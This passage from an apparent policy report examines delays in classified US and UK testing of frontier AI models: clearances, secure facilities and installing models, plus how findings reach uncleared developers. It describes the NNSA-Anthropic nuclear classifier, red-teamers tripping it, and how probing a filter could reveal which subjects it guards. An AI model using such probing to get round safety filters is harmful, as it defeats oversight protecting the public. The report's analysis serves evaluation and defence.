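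Most of the errors arose because DCSA removed the slowest tenth of applicants separately at each stage. To calculate an average for the fastest 90 percent, it should have removed the tenth of applicants with the longest total waits and then averaged each stage for everyone else. DCSA's method could exclude one person's slow investigation and another's slow adjudication from the stage averages, even if neither person had an unusually long wait overall.

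From 2020 to 2024, DCSA calculated clearance times in a way that made every stage look faster than it was. The mistake affected the figures for 95 percent of clearances completed across the government. At the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the first stage appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36. The mistake also led officials to believe that the Department of Defense had met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

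DCSA has corrected the calculation for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the 2026 figures should not contain this error, though they may contain others. GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no adequate process for checking the reliability of the data it collects. The office's measure also left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting their forms. The office planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026.

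Comparisons with the years before 2025 are unreliable, and an apparent improvement of a few days means little. The main finding still holds, because the known errors mostly made the process look faster. They give no reason to think that new testers get their clearances within a month.

### The Department of Energy's Q and L

Testers who work with nuclear weapons information need the Department of Energy's own clearances. According to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025), initial clearances at the Secret level, which corresponds to the department's L clearance, took 96 days in January to March 2025, down from 101 days in the previous quarter.

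The evidence for the higher-level Q clearance is older. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022) reported 105 days for initial clearances at the Top Secret level in January to March 2022. ClearanceJobs later reported that the department's times stayed steady through fiscal year 2024, but government-wide Top Secret times lengthened between 2022 and 2025. Planning on 105 days for a Q clearance today would leave little margin for error.

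These figures are much lower than the 243 days for defence contractors, but they come from earlier years, before the government began counting all cases, so they don't show that the department would clear the same person twice as fast.

Renewals are slower. A Top Secret reinvestigation took 239 days in early 2025. The department told the advisory committee that it now opens a reinvestigation only when it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or something an employee has reported, so the figure reflects difficult cases.

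NNSA's weapons scientists already have Q clearances, so the wait mainly affects the people they work with. An AI engineer who knows how to draw hidden knowledge out of a model may never have needed a clearance. Based on the 2022 figure, that engineer would miss three 30-day tests before being able to discuss Secret Restricted Data with the scientists.

### British targets and a missing record

Britain sets shorter targets. UK Security Vetting aims to complete 85 percent of Counter Terrorist Checks (CTC) and Security Checks (SC) within 25 days, and 85 percent of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. It can meet these targets even if about one applicant in seven waits much longer.

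In April 2022, UK Security Vetting completed only 7 percent of DV cases on time. The government has since reported a recovery, but ministers have refused to publish detailed figures. Outsiders can therefore only compare Britain's targets with America's results, a comparison that favours Britain.

If vetting meets its targets, a new security engineer at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could have Security Check (SC) clearance about a month after applying, while a colleague who needs Developed Vetting (DV) would wait about three months. Another collapse in vetting like that of 2022 would harm AISI less than a similar failure would harm the NSA, because many AISI researchers can start testing models with only the basic checks. It would do the most harm in the few posts that deal with intelligence, where AISI has the fewest substitutes.

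### One tester, eight test windows

Suppose a contractor hired a tester to work on the classified cyber benchmark and entered them into the clearance process on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The tester has never held a clearance, and each stage takes the average time for contractors.

The application reaches the investigators on 22 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, gives 1 August as the deadline for the benchmark, but the investigators do not finish until 27 September. Adjudication takes another four months, so the tester gets a clearance on 31 January 2027, six months after the benchmark was due. By then, eight 30-day test windows could have opened and closed.

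The result depends on which average applies:

| Assumption | Days | Clearance granted | 30-day windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor average, Top Secret | 243 | 31 January 2027 | 8 |
| Contractor average, Secret | 197 | 16 December 2026 | 6 |
| Government-wide average, Top Secret level, fastest 90% | 148 | 28 October 2026 | 4 |
| Government target, Top Secret level | 75 | 16 August 2026 | 2 |

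Even if the government met its own clearance target, the tester would miss the deadline and two complete windows. Faster processing would help a great deal with building a permanent team, but no plausible improvement would let an agency see a new model, hire an expert on it and clear that person before the 30 days ran out.

The average doesn't reliably predict how long any one person's clearance will take, and a simple case might take half as long. A classified test also needs three other approvals besides the clearance.

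Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but it contains no provision for clearing the recruits faster. Contractors can't avoid the wait by applying early for clearances for people they might need. Jones points out that the rules forbid them to build up a "cache of cleared employees", and the Department of Energy forbids its own offices to do the same.

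CISA, which helps run the benchmark, already has a queue. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after the previous year's cuts. Not all of the 250 would have tested AI models, but an agency that has lost about a third of its staff can't easily wait eight months for any of them.

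### Three shortcuts

#### Interim clearances

A contractor's employee can sometimes get temporary access before the investigation ends. According to Jones, the authorities must have found no adverse information about the applicant, and the access normally lasts no more than a year. They can withdraw it if they later find such information, and the employee cannot appeal.

An interim Top Secret clearance could be enough for a cyber test that uses ordinary Top Secret information. It is much less useful for nuclear work, because the holder can see Restricted Data only up to the Secret level, and only if they already have a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation. A newcomer has no such clearance and so cannot see any Restricted Data. For SCI, the authority that controls the information decides whether to accept an interim clearance.

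Nobody publishes how long an interim clearance takes, though for many contractors that time determines when a tester can start.

#### Preliminary decisions

The second shortcut lets people enter the building and start work, though not classified work, while the full investigation continues. An agency decides whether to allow this after checking the person's form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative records. From April to June 2026, this process took an average of 24 days for jobs at the Top Secret level of risk and 11 days for jobs at the Secret level.

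The council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting can start this way. The estimate is rough because the council has to collect the data from agencies one by one, and only about half responded in the latest round it describes. The estimate also covers many jobs that involve no secrets.

A new recruit without a clearance can write unclassified test questions, build the software that runs a test, or measure a model against public benchmarks. CAISI leads unclassified tests, so a recruit there could do useful work within weeks. The recruit could not see the classified cyber benchmark or grade answers on weapon design.

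#### Transferring an existing clearance

The fastest option by far is to hire someone who already has a clearance. When a person with a current clearance moves within the Department of Defense to a post that requires the same level or lower, officials take an average of two days to accept the clearance. Jones, whose employer makes money from job advertisements, concludes that an organisation in a hurry should often look for someone already cleared instead of sponsoring a new applicant. NIST evidently agreed, since it asked for a current clearance when advertising for a hacking specialist.

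The two-day figure applies only within the Department of Defense. A tester who moves from a defence contractor to CAISI or a national laboratory needs a different agency to accept their clearance, and GAO found that the government lacks reliable data on how often agencies do this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is developing a system to speed up transfers between intelligence agencies.

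ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting may also stop someone from moving to a new contract or special access programme, even while they keep working in a trusted position. Contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

Transferring a clearance does not create a new cleared tester. If CAISI recruits a hacker from the NSA, the NSA has one fewer. The government gains only if the hacker's previous work was less important, or if the two agencies share the work, as the TRAINS Taskforce allows. Millions of people hold US clearances, but few of them can design a good test for a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire those who can.

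### The citizenship rule

US clearances are for US citizens, with rare exceptions such as the Department of Energy's limited authorizations for foreigners. Contractors cannot get interim clearances for non-citizens either.

The citizenship requirement excludes some of the people an AI testing team would most like to recruit, since many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Those who have become American citizens can apply like anyone else, so the share of researchers born abroad overstates how many the rule excludes. That share may be a better guide to how many face a slow investigation, because relatives and former homes overseas remain relevant after naturalisation.

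Testers who are not yet US citizens face a delay of years. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, so someone who became one in June 2026 could apply in 2031 and, at the current average clearance time for contractors, might hold a Top Secret clearance in 2032. A researcher on a temporary work visa has to obtain permanent residence first. That researcher could instead move to London and become eligible for an SC clearance after two to five years, without changing nationality.

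The US rule addresses a serious risk. A foreign government may have legal power over its citizens or be able to threaten their relatives at home, and a background check may not reveal either kind of pressure in time. But the rule is a crude test of loyalty, and it does more harm in AI than in fields where most experts are American.

Agencies can reduce this problem by dividing the work. Foreign researchers can develop methods and run unclassified tests, often at a company or university, and cleared Americans can apply those methods to the classified part. This works well when the method can be written down, but less well in open-ended red-teaming, where an expert chooses each question based on the last answer. The person with the best sense of how the model behaves may not be allowed to see those answers.

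## How long it takes to open a secure site and run a model in it

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, got an OpenAI model running on a classified supercomputer 210 days after announcing the agreement. The laboratory already had guarded buildings, cleared staff and the supercomputer. An office without these must first open a secure room and get a computer system approved, and a company that wants to take part may need a facility clearance. Officials can run a classified test within the 30 days of early access only if they finish nearly all of this work before the model arrives.

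### Opening a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued, allows people to store, process, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The facility must be accredited before its first use, so a team cannot start work there while accreditation is pending.

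The process starts with a sponsor. Only the head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, can accredit a SCIF. CAISI is part of NIST, which is not an intelligence agency, so it would presumably have to ask one to accredit a room. A company also needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, according to *An overview of what's required*, a guide by Adamo Security, a firm in the SCIF business. The sponsor shows that the company needs classified information and advises on design and construction.

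The accrediting official reviews the design before construction starts. *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, sets detailed standards for soundproof walls, locks, alarms and protection against electronic eavesdropping. The sponsor also needs a plan for keeping the building site secure, because a spy could hide a microphone in a wall during construction.

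Inspectors then compare the finished room with the approved design, and the official issues the accreditation. If a builder closes up a wall before anyone has checked inside it, the inspectors may want it reopened.

Directive 705 sets no deadline or budget for any of these steps. The wait depends on how much construction the room needs and how soon the sponsor's inspectors are free. An office that converts a room inside a guarded government building has far less work to do than a company starting with a rented floor in an office block.

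If a room cannot meet the standard, the agency head can grant a waiver for a documented mission need. The head may delegate that decision, but not to the official who accredits the room. A waiver can avoid an expensive rebuild, but other agencies may then be unable to use the room.

Accreditation can also expire. According to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, since March 2022 an accreditation must state its expiry date if it has one, and the occupants need a new letter to continue after that date. The technical specifications change about every 18 months, so they may change during a long project.

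### Clearing the company

An AI developer does not always need a facility clearance for a classified test, because its model is normally unclassified and government staff can run it without telling the company what they asked. The developer does need one if its engineers have to see classified questions or answers, for instance to find out why the model performs badly on the secure system.

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for specific classified work. The company then signs a security agreement with the government. It also names a senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, who all need personal clearances at the level the company is seeking.

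The company's wait therefore depends partly on how long its managers take to get their clearances. A start-up whose managers had never held clearances could expect to wait about eight months for them to get Top Secret clearances, unless officials accepted interim ones.

Officials also have to check for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares foreign holdings of 5 percent or more of its shares, foreign directors, and substantial foreign debts or income. If the stake is small, a formal board resolution excluding the investor from classified work may be enough. A company under foreign control may have to give government-approved US citizens authority over that work. These arrangements take time to negotiate, and a new investor can trigger another review. Several leading AI developers have raised money from sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf, so this check is unlikely to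 be a formality for them.

Britain's Facility Security Clearance, formerly List X, is more closely tied to buildings. A company needs it to keep SECRET or TOP SECRET material at its own premises in the UK. The company must also have a sponsor with a contract that requires the clearance. AISI does not need the clearance because it is part of a government department, but a company that used SECRET information in its own offices to build a test for AISI would. Altering the premises could easily take longer than SC checks on the managers.

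### Getting the model onto a classified system

The agency and the developer first agree on who may use the model, for what purpose, and what happens to it afterwards. They then choose where it will run. The agency can install a copy of the weights on its own classified computers, or use a commercial cloud that is already approved for classified information and offers the model as a service.

Installing the weights gives testers more control, since they can repeat a test months later on exactly the same model. But the developer must let its most valuable asset leave its buildings. RAND, a research organisation, argues that protecting weights from malicious actors will matter more as models become more capable, and that adequate security could require heavy investment. A developer may reasonably want to inspect the agency's security arrangements before handing over a model that nobody else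 has.

The computer system that runs the model needs an authorization to operate. For intelligence systems, this approval is governed by ODNI's *ICD 503*, which treats it as a decision about risk. The system's owner works out how sensitive the data are and sets up security measures to match. Assessors test those measures, and a senior official then either accepts the remaining risk or has the owner fix something. Under the directive, agencies are meant to accept one another's decisions instead of repeating the whole assessment.

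The system also needs enough AI chips. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs with a median time of 42.6 hours. A team running one copy of the model at a time would need roughly 20 days for those runs, or two-thirds of a 30-day test window. It could finish in a few days if it had enough chips to do all the runs at once. AISI could use ordinary commercial computing for this, but a classified site has only the chips already installed and secured there.

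### Venado: 210 days at a site that was already open

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024 and always planned to move it to a secure network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The dates of the OpenAI project are unusually well documented:

- On 30 January 2025, the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)).
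- In May, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of a model called o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, as reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.
- On 28 August, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado, which by then was on a classified network.

The sources differ on when Venado changed networks. Vox gives August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory said in its August announcement that it happened "earlier this year." In mid-May, the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the machine as moving, so the change may have taken most of the summer.

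The agreement allowed for different models in OpenAI's o-series. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* referred to "o1 or another o-series model", so Los Alamos could take o3, which OpenAI released to the public only in April 2025. When Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. OpenAI researchers with clearances were to advise on the project.

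Carrying the weights to New Mexico was probably the quickest part of the project. The August announcement came roughly three months after the weights arrived, and most of the other work was on the machine and its network.

Computing for a classified test can displace other users, as happened on the Venado supercomputer. Only 2,560 of its 3,480 superchips include the graphics processors best suited to AI. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and a laboratory director told Vox that demand for the OpenAI model was immediately overwhelming. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several scientific projects that had been using it. Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, partly for this reason. Such machines can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now last only about three to five years.

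Los Alamos installed o3 mainly to help its scientists with work such as research on ageing plutonium, rather than to test whether the model was dangerous. A testing team would have fewer users and could perhaps manage with a smaller computer. But it would have to put its questions, graders and scoring software onto the secure system, which Los Alamos did not need to do for ordinary research.

### Commercial models in a Top Secret cloud

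Microsoft needed longer to bring OpenAI's models to American intelligence agencies, partly because nobody had done it before. The company spent 18 months on the system and overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). William Chappell, the executive in charge, said his team was not sure how to do it when they started in 2022.

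GPT-4 went live in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud on 2 May 2024, but agencies still had to test and accredit it before they could use it for classified work. William Chappell of Microsoft would not predict when they would finish, because the government controls that process, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

The final government approval took another 259 days. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) that 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud had authorization under ICD 503, including the service that provides OpenAI's models. The same service had been approved for sensitive but unclassified government data in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. The whole project took more than two years, and the final approval took about a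 third of that time.

Secrecy does not explain all of the delay in cases like these. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a Department of Defense platform for unclassified work (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In June, the launch was due in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform's security rating, Impact Level 5, is the department's highest for unclassified information.

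| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (unclassified) | OpenAI announces the plan, 9 February 2026 | ChatGPT goes live, 31 August 2026 | 203 |
| Venado (classified) | Los Alamos announces the agreement, 30 January 2025 | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running, 28 August 2025 | 210 |
| Microsoft's cloud (Top Secret) | GPT-4 goes live for testing, 2 May 2024 | Microsoft announces the authorization, 16 January 2025 | 259 |

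The intervals cover different parts of the process, so a Top Secret cloud may be more than 49 days slower than a classified supercomputer. Microsoft's figure leaves out the 18 months of work before GPT-4 went live, and the others leave out any negotiations before the announcements. All three are also for first installations, which are normally the slowest.

### Models change faster than first installations

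Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about five months later. Each installation in the table took longer than that. If an agency had signed an agreement for Fable 5 the day it was released and worked as fast as Los Alamos, it would have had the model running in late December at the earliest, seven weeks after the release of Fable 5.2.

This would be a hopeless position if every approval began again with each model. Most of them don't:

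| Approval or task | When a new model arrives | What can force a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF accreditation | Carries over | Expiry, major building work or a lapse in security |
| Facility clearance | Carries over | A different developer, or a change in ownership |
| Testers' clearances | Carry over | Testers may need access to additional secrets |
| Agreement with the developer | Carries over if it covers future models | A model or use outside its terms |
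| Authorization to operate | Often carries over, after a review of the changes | New hardware, software or network connections |
| Transfer of the weights | Repeat for each model | – |
| Checking the installed copy and the test software | Repeat for each model | – |

The authorization to operate matters most here. Microsoft obtained approval for a service that can offer several models and named GPT-4o as one of them, although it had put GPT-4 into the cloud the previous May. Officials can treat adding another model to that service as a change to an approved system instead of a new system.

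A more recent example comes from unclassified work. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for unclassified cloud services.

Axios reported that NNSA's classified pilot with Claude 3 Sonnet ran long enough for the agency to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same project.

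Officials still have to judge whether an existing approval can carry over to a new model. The new model may need a newer version of the software that runs it, or more memory than the old chips have. It may also be able to do things that the original assessors never considered. An official who approved a chatbot that summarises documents would have good reason to look again before allowing a model that can break into computer networks, even if both run on the same machine.

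Agreements can also save time. NIST says CAISI's May 2026 agreements are flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. If they cover each developer's future models, as the Venado agreement covered a whole series, lawyers will not have to start again for every release.

### What the secure copy may lack

A classified system often has no connection to the internet. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is "air-gapped", meaning physically or logically isolated from outside networks. The original GPT-4 installation there was static, so it could read files that users gave it but could not learn from them. This prevents the model from retaining a classified question and later revealing it to someone else.

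Isolation matters little when a weapons scientist is asking the model questions about physics, but much more when testers are evaluating an agent, a model that works through a long task using other software. On a computer with internet access, an agent might search for a manual, download a program, find that it does not work and look for another. On an isolated system, it may fail at the first step, and testers could then conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is.

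In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official complaining about GenAI.mil said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce work that took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no way to connect its models to other software or build agents. The estimate comes from one anonymous person and concerns office work on an unclassified platform, but the same missing connections would limit a model in a test.

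Testers can copy manuals, software packages and saved web pages onto the secure system before the test. Somebody has to choose this material without knowing what the model will need, and security staff have to check it for malicious code. The saved pages also go out of date. This approach works best for tests on a simulated company network, such as AISI's Zero Energy, because the model's targets are already inside the simulation, and worst for tests in which a beginner plans an attack using everything on the web.

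The secure copy can differ from the public product in other ways. Testing a version with reduced safeguards reveals little about what the public could get from the model. Government versions may also have their own instructions and features. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, for example, launched with chat, files, projects and customised chatbots, with other features planned for later.

A tester can use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that the secure site received the same weights the developer intends to release. The fingerprint does not show whether the software around the weights differs. A more practical check is to give the public and secure versions the same unclassified tests. If the secure version scores much lower, the testers should fix their setup before drawing conclusions about the model. If the testing takes place before release, the developer would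 have to run the tests of the public version on its own computers.

### Sharing space and using approved clouds

Sharing another organisation's secure room is usually easier than opening a new one. Directive 705 requires agencies to build and run SCIFs so that other intelligence agencies can use them, and a SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available to them. Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), a tenant that shares a room accepts its existing accreditation instead of having it accredited again.

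The paperwork for sharing an existing SCIF can be short. The visiting organisation uses ODNI's *SCIF Co-Use or Joint Use Request and MOA* form to state how long it needs the room and why. Once the parties have completed, approved and exchanged the form, it serves as their formal agreement. Everyone who works in a shared SCIF must still meet the standards for access to SCI. A contractor also enters the date its contract ends, so it may have to apply again if its project overruns.

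Sharing works less smoothly in practice. *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals*, an article by Spangler and Adler for the defence industry, describes significant shortfalls in how the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies accept one another's SCIFs. The article takes the point of view of industry, which pays for some of the duplicated work. But the complaint is plausible, because an official who accepts another agency's SCIF takes on some of the blame if secrets leak from it and gains little if the visitors' project succeeds.

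An office may also be able to reuse a secure room that has recently gone out of use. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) allows officials to re-accredit such a room once under the older standards if it lost its accreditation less than a year ago and has stayed controlled at the Secret level. This could avoid much rebuilding if the office finds a suitable room in time.

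Testers who borrow a SCIF still need an approved computer system with the model on it. If CAISI's testers borrowed one from the NSA, for example, they might be able to use the NSA's network, but then the NSA would control their schedule and would probably put its own work first. A SCIF built as office space may also lack the electricity and cooling for a large set of AI chips, in which case the testers would have to connect to a classified data centre elsewhere.

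Pre-approved clouds solve much of the computer problem. Microsoft's authorization also covers a product that lets customers install open models or bring their own, so a tester could in principle use it for a model that Microsoft does not sell. A harder problem is that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop their own models, so a competing developer may not want to put the weights of an unreleased model in their clouds.

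No single cloud service is likely to offer every model a government wants to test. The Department of Defense learned the risk of relying on one supplier after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the department's technology, said in September that it had depended on a single company's model and had since moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to others. After more than six months, the move was still unfinished. Much of that time presumably went into rebuilding software that soldiers and analysts used every day, which a small testing team would not have to do. But even a team with an approved system cannot use it to test a model that another part of the government has banned from it.

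Testers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the model outside the SCIF. They run it on an ordinary system with internet access, give it unclassified tasks, and carry a record of its answers into the SCIF for cleared experts to assess. Information usually moves into a classified system far more easily than it comes out. Running the model outside also lets testers use the newest version with all its tools, and they don't need AI chips in a classified system.

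Testing on an unclassified system reaches its limit when an expert wants to ask a follow-up question. Suppose the model proposes two solutions to a problem in weapon design and the expert knows that one of them works. Asking for more detail about that one could reveal which solution works to anyone who can read the system's records. The expert could hide the choice by asking about both, but that doubles the work, and after a few more rounds there would be too many branches to follow and the testers would need to run the model inside a secure site.

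## How results reach people without clearances

A classified test makes an AI model safer only if the results reach someone who can change the model. Most engineers who could change it have no security clearance, and a cleared tester who describes a fault to them too precisely may be breaking the law. NNSA and Anthropic's work on Claude is the best-documented attempt to work around this problem. They took more than a year to get from the first tests to a tool the company could use.

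### From secret tests to a filter

NNSA began testing Claude in a Top Secret cloud in April 2024. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The work continued well beyond the pilot. According to *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Briefly's digest of a WIRED article, Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security policy, told the magazine that NNSA had gone on to test successive Claude models and give the company feedback.

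That feedback is not public. After a year of testing, NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. The signs distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Such a list can describe a topic or a pattern of questions without including the answers.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. The two organisations tested it on invented conversations instead of real ones, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect its secrets. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic generated more from them, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which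 checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. It detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and did not flag any harmless prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labelled the remaining 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign.

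The test probably included too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare. The classifier's only mistakes were missed weapons queries, which made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the weapons queries. About 73 percent of the prompts must therefore have been weapons queries, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still have a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

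False alarms matter because nearly everyone who discusses nuclear subjects with Claude is harmless. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 dangerous ones. With a false alarm rate of one percent, the classifier would flag 1,000 of the harmless conversations and 19 of the dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A separate step, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running and so had not written their questions with it in mind. That makes this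 better evidence than the invented prompts, but Anthropic has not said how many of the red-teamers' attempts the classifier missed.

A filter built from a government list can leak part of that list. Someone who can see which questions it blocks can try hundreds of variations and work out which subjects worry the weapons experts. A filter that silently flags conversations reveals much less to such a person than one that refuses to answer.

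The list describes what dangerous users ask, so it stays useful when Anthropic releases a new version of Claude. A detailed report on Claude 3 Sonnet's mistakes would have been out of date by the time NNSA cleared it for release.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Another developer could copy the approach but would presumably need NNSA's agreement to see the list.

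### Does a model without secrets need a filter?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is unnecessary.

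Khlaaf's premise is hard to check. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude on classified documents, but some secrets have appeared in public text, which is why the Department of Energy forbids its employees to comment on them. Anthropic cannot tell which passages in its training data are both secret and correct. Only people who know the secrets can, so her argument is actually a reason for NNSA to test the model.

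Her conclusion also does not follow from the premise. A model could combine public facts into something sensitive, as the student John Aristotle Phillips did on paper in 1976. A would-be bomb maker also may not need today's secrets, since the original nuclear science is 80 years old, as Briefly's digest notes. A filter that detects attempts to build a crude weapon could be useful even if every answer is publicly available.

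But this last point also supports Khlaaf's argument. If the answers are in a library, blocking them in Claude does little more than delay a determined builder. The builder would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

Her argument is strongest on the published numbers. They measure how well the classifier recognises worrying questions, but not whether Claude could have answered them. A classifier could score 100 percent even if the model it screens couldn't give a useful answer to any of those questions.

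NNSA probably has a good idea of what Claude knew. It could help settle the argument with one sentence, such as "the model gave no correct help beyond what is in open textbooks". However, that sentence would comment on the technical accuracy of the model's answers. Also, if NNSA gave the same assurance about each new model and then one year declined to, people would infer that the newest model had given correct help beyond what is in textbooks.

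### Sharing a finding without the secret behind it

#### Summaries

NNSA's list is an example of a sanitised summary. For this kind of summary, someone with access to the classified information rewrites the finding to leave that information out, and a classification reviewer checks the new version before its release.

This works well when the recipient can act without knowing the reason. An engineer can follow the instruction "watch for questions of this kind", but can do very little with "one of the model's answers was more accurate than we would like". Even with a good instruction, an engineer who does not know why a question is dangerous cannot easily judge a similar question that the list does not mention. Anthropic could partly make up for this by sending its results back to NNSA and asking whether the labels were right.

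Findings about software flaws are easier to share, because a software maker can fix a flaw without knowing which model found it or which foreign hackers were looking for it. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of such flaws and decides which are most urgent. The government has not named the participating companies or published the terms of their participation, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

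Sometimes the public sees only that a developer has changed something. In June, the Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within ninety minutes. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Officials must have told Anthropic enough to guide the changes, but other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, could not learn from a private conversation.

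#### Stand-in tests

Officials can also help build an unclassified test that resembles the secret one. Scale AI, for example, developed the chemistry test DualChem with CAISSI. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company asked the government which national security subject to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale could act on that choice without being told the reasons for it or seeing an intelligence report.

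A stand-in test can produce findings that any developer can act on without a clearance or a secure room. For example, Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern.

It is hard to know whether the open stand-in measures the right thing. Cleared testers could check by running the same models through it and the classified test. If five models finished in the same order on both, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since five models can finish in 120 different orders. The government could then tell developers that the open test was a reasonable guide to the classified one, without releasing any secret questions or scores. No such comparison between DualChem and a classified test is public.

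The match may not last if developers train their models on the stand-in. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private to prevent this, but developers must then rely on someone else to run the test, and they learn less about which answers were wrong.

Published methods let developers build their own tests. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "SI-driven uplift", the extra help a person gets from advanced AI ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The comment period runs until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

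#### Cleared staff at the developer

A developer can employ people who already hold clearances, as OpenAI did for its project at Los Alamos. The government can tell these employees the full finding if it decides they need to know it. Nobody has published how many cleared employees the leading developers have.

Suppose an engineer with a clearance learns that a certain line of questioning leads the model to state a real secret. Almost none of the engineer's colleagues have clearances, but they will have to read, test and maintain any rule written to block those questions. A rule precise enough to work may reveal the secret, so the engineer still needs government reviewers to approve the wording.

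Even so, a cleared engineer can make the summary much better. Weapons scientists may not know that a developer could remove an entire subject from the training data, or make a filter broad enough to conceal which question matters. Someone who understands both the finding and the model can suggest a fix that reveals very little about the finding.

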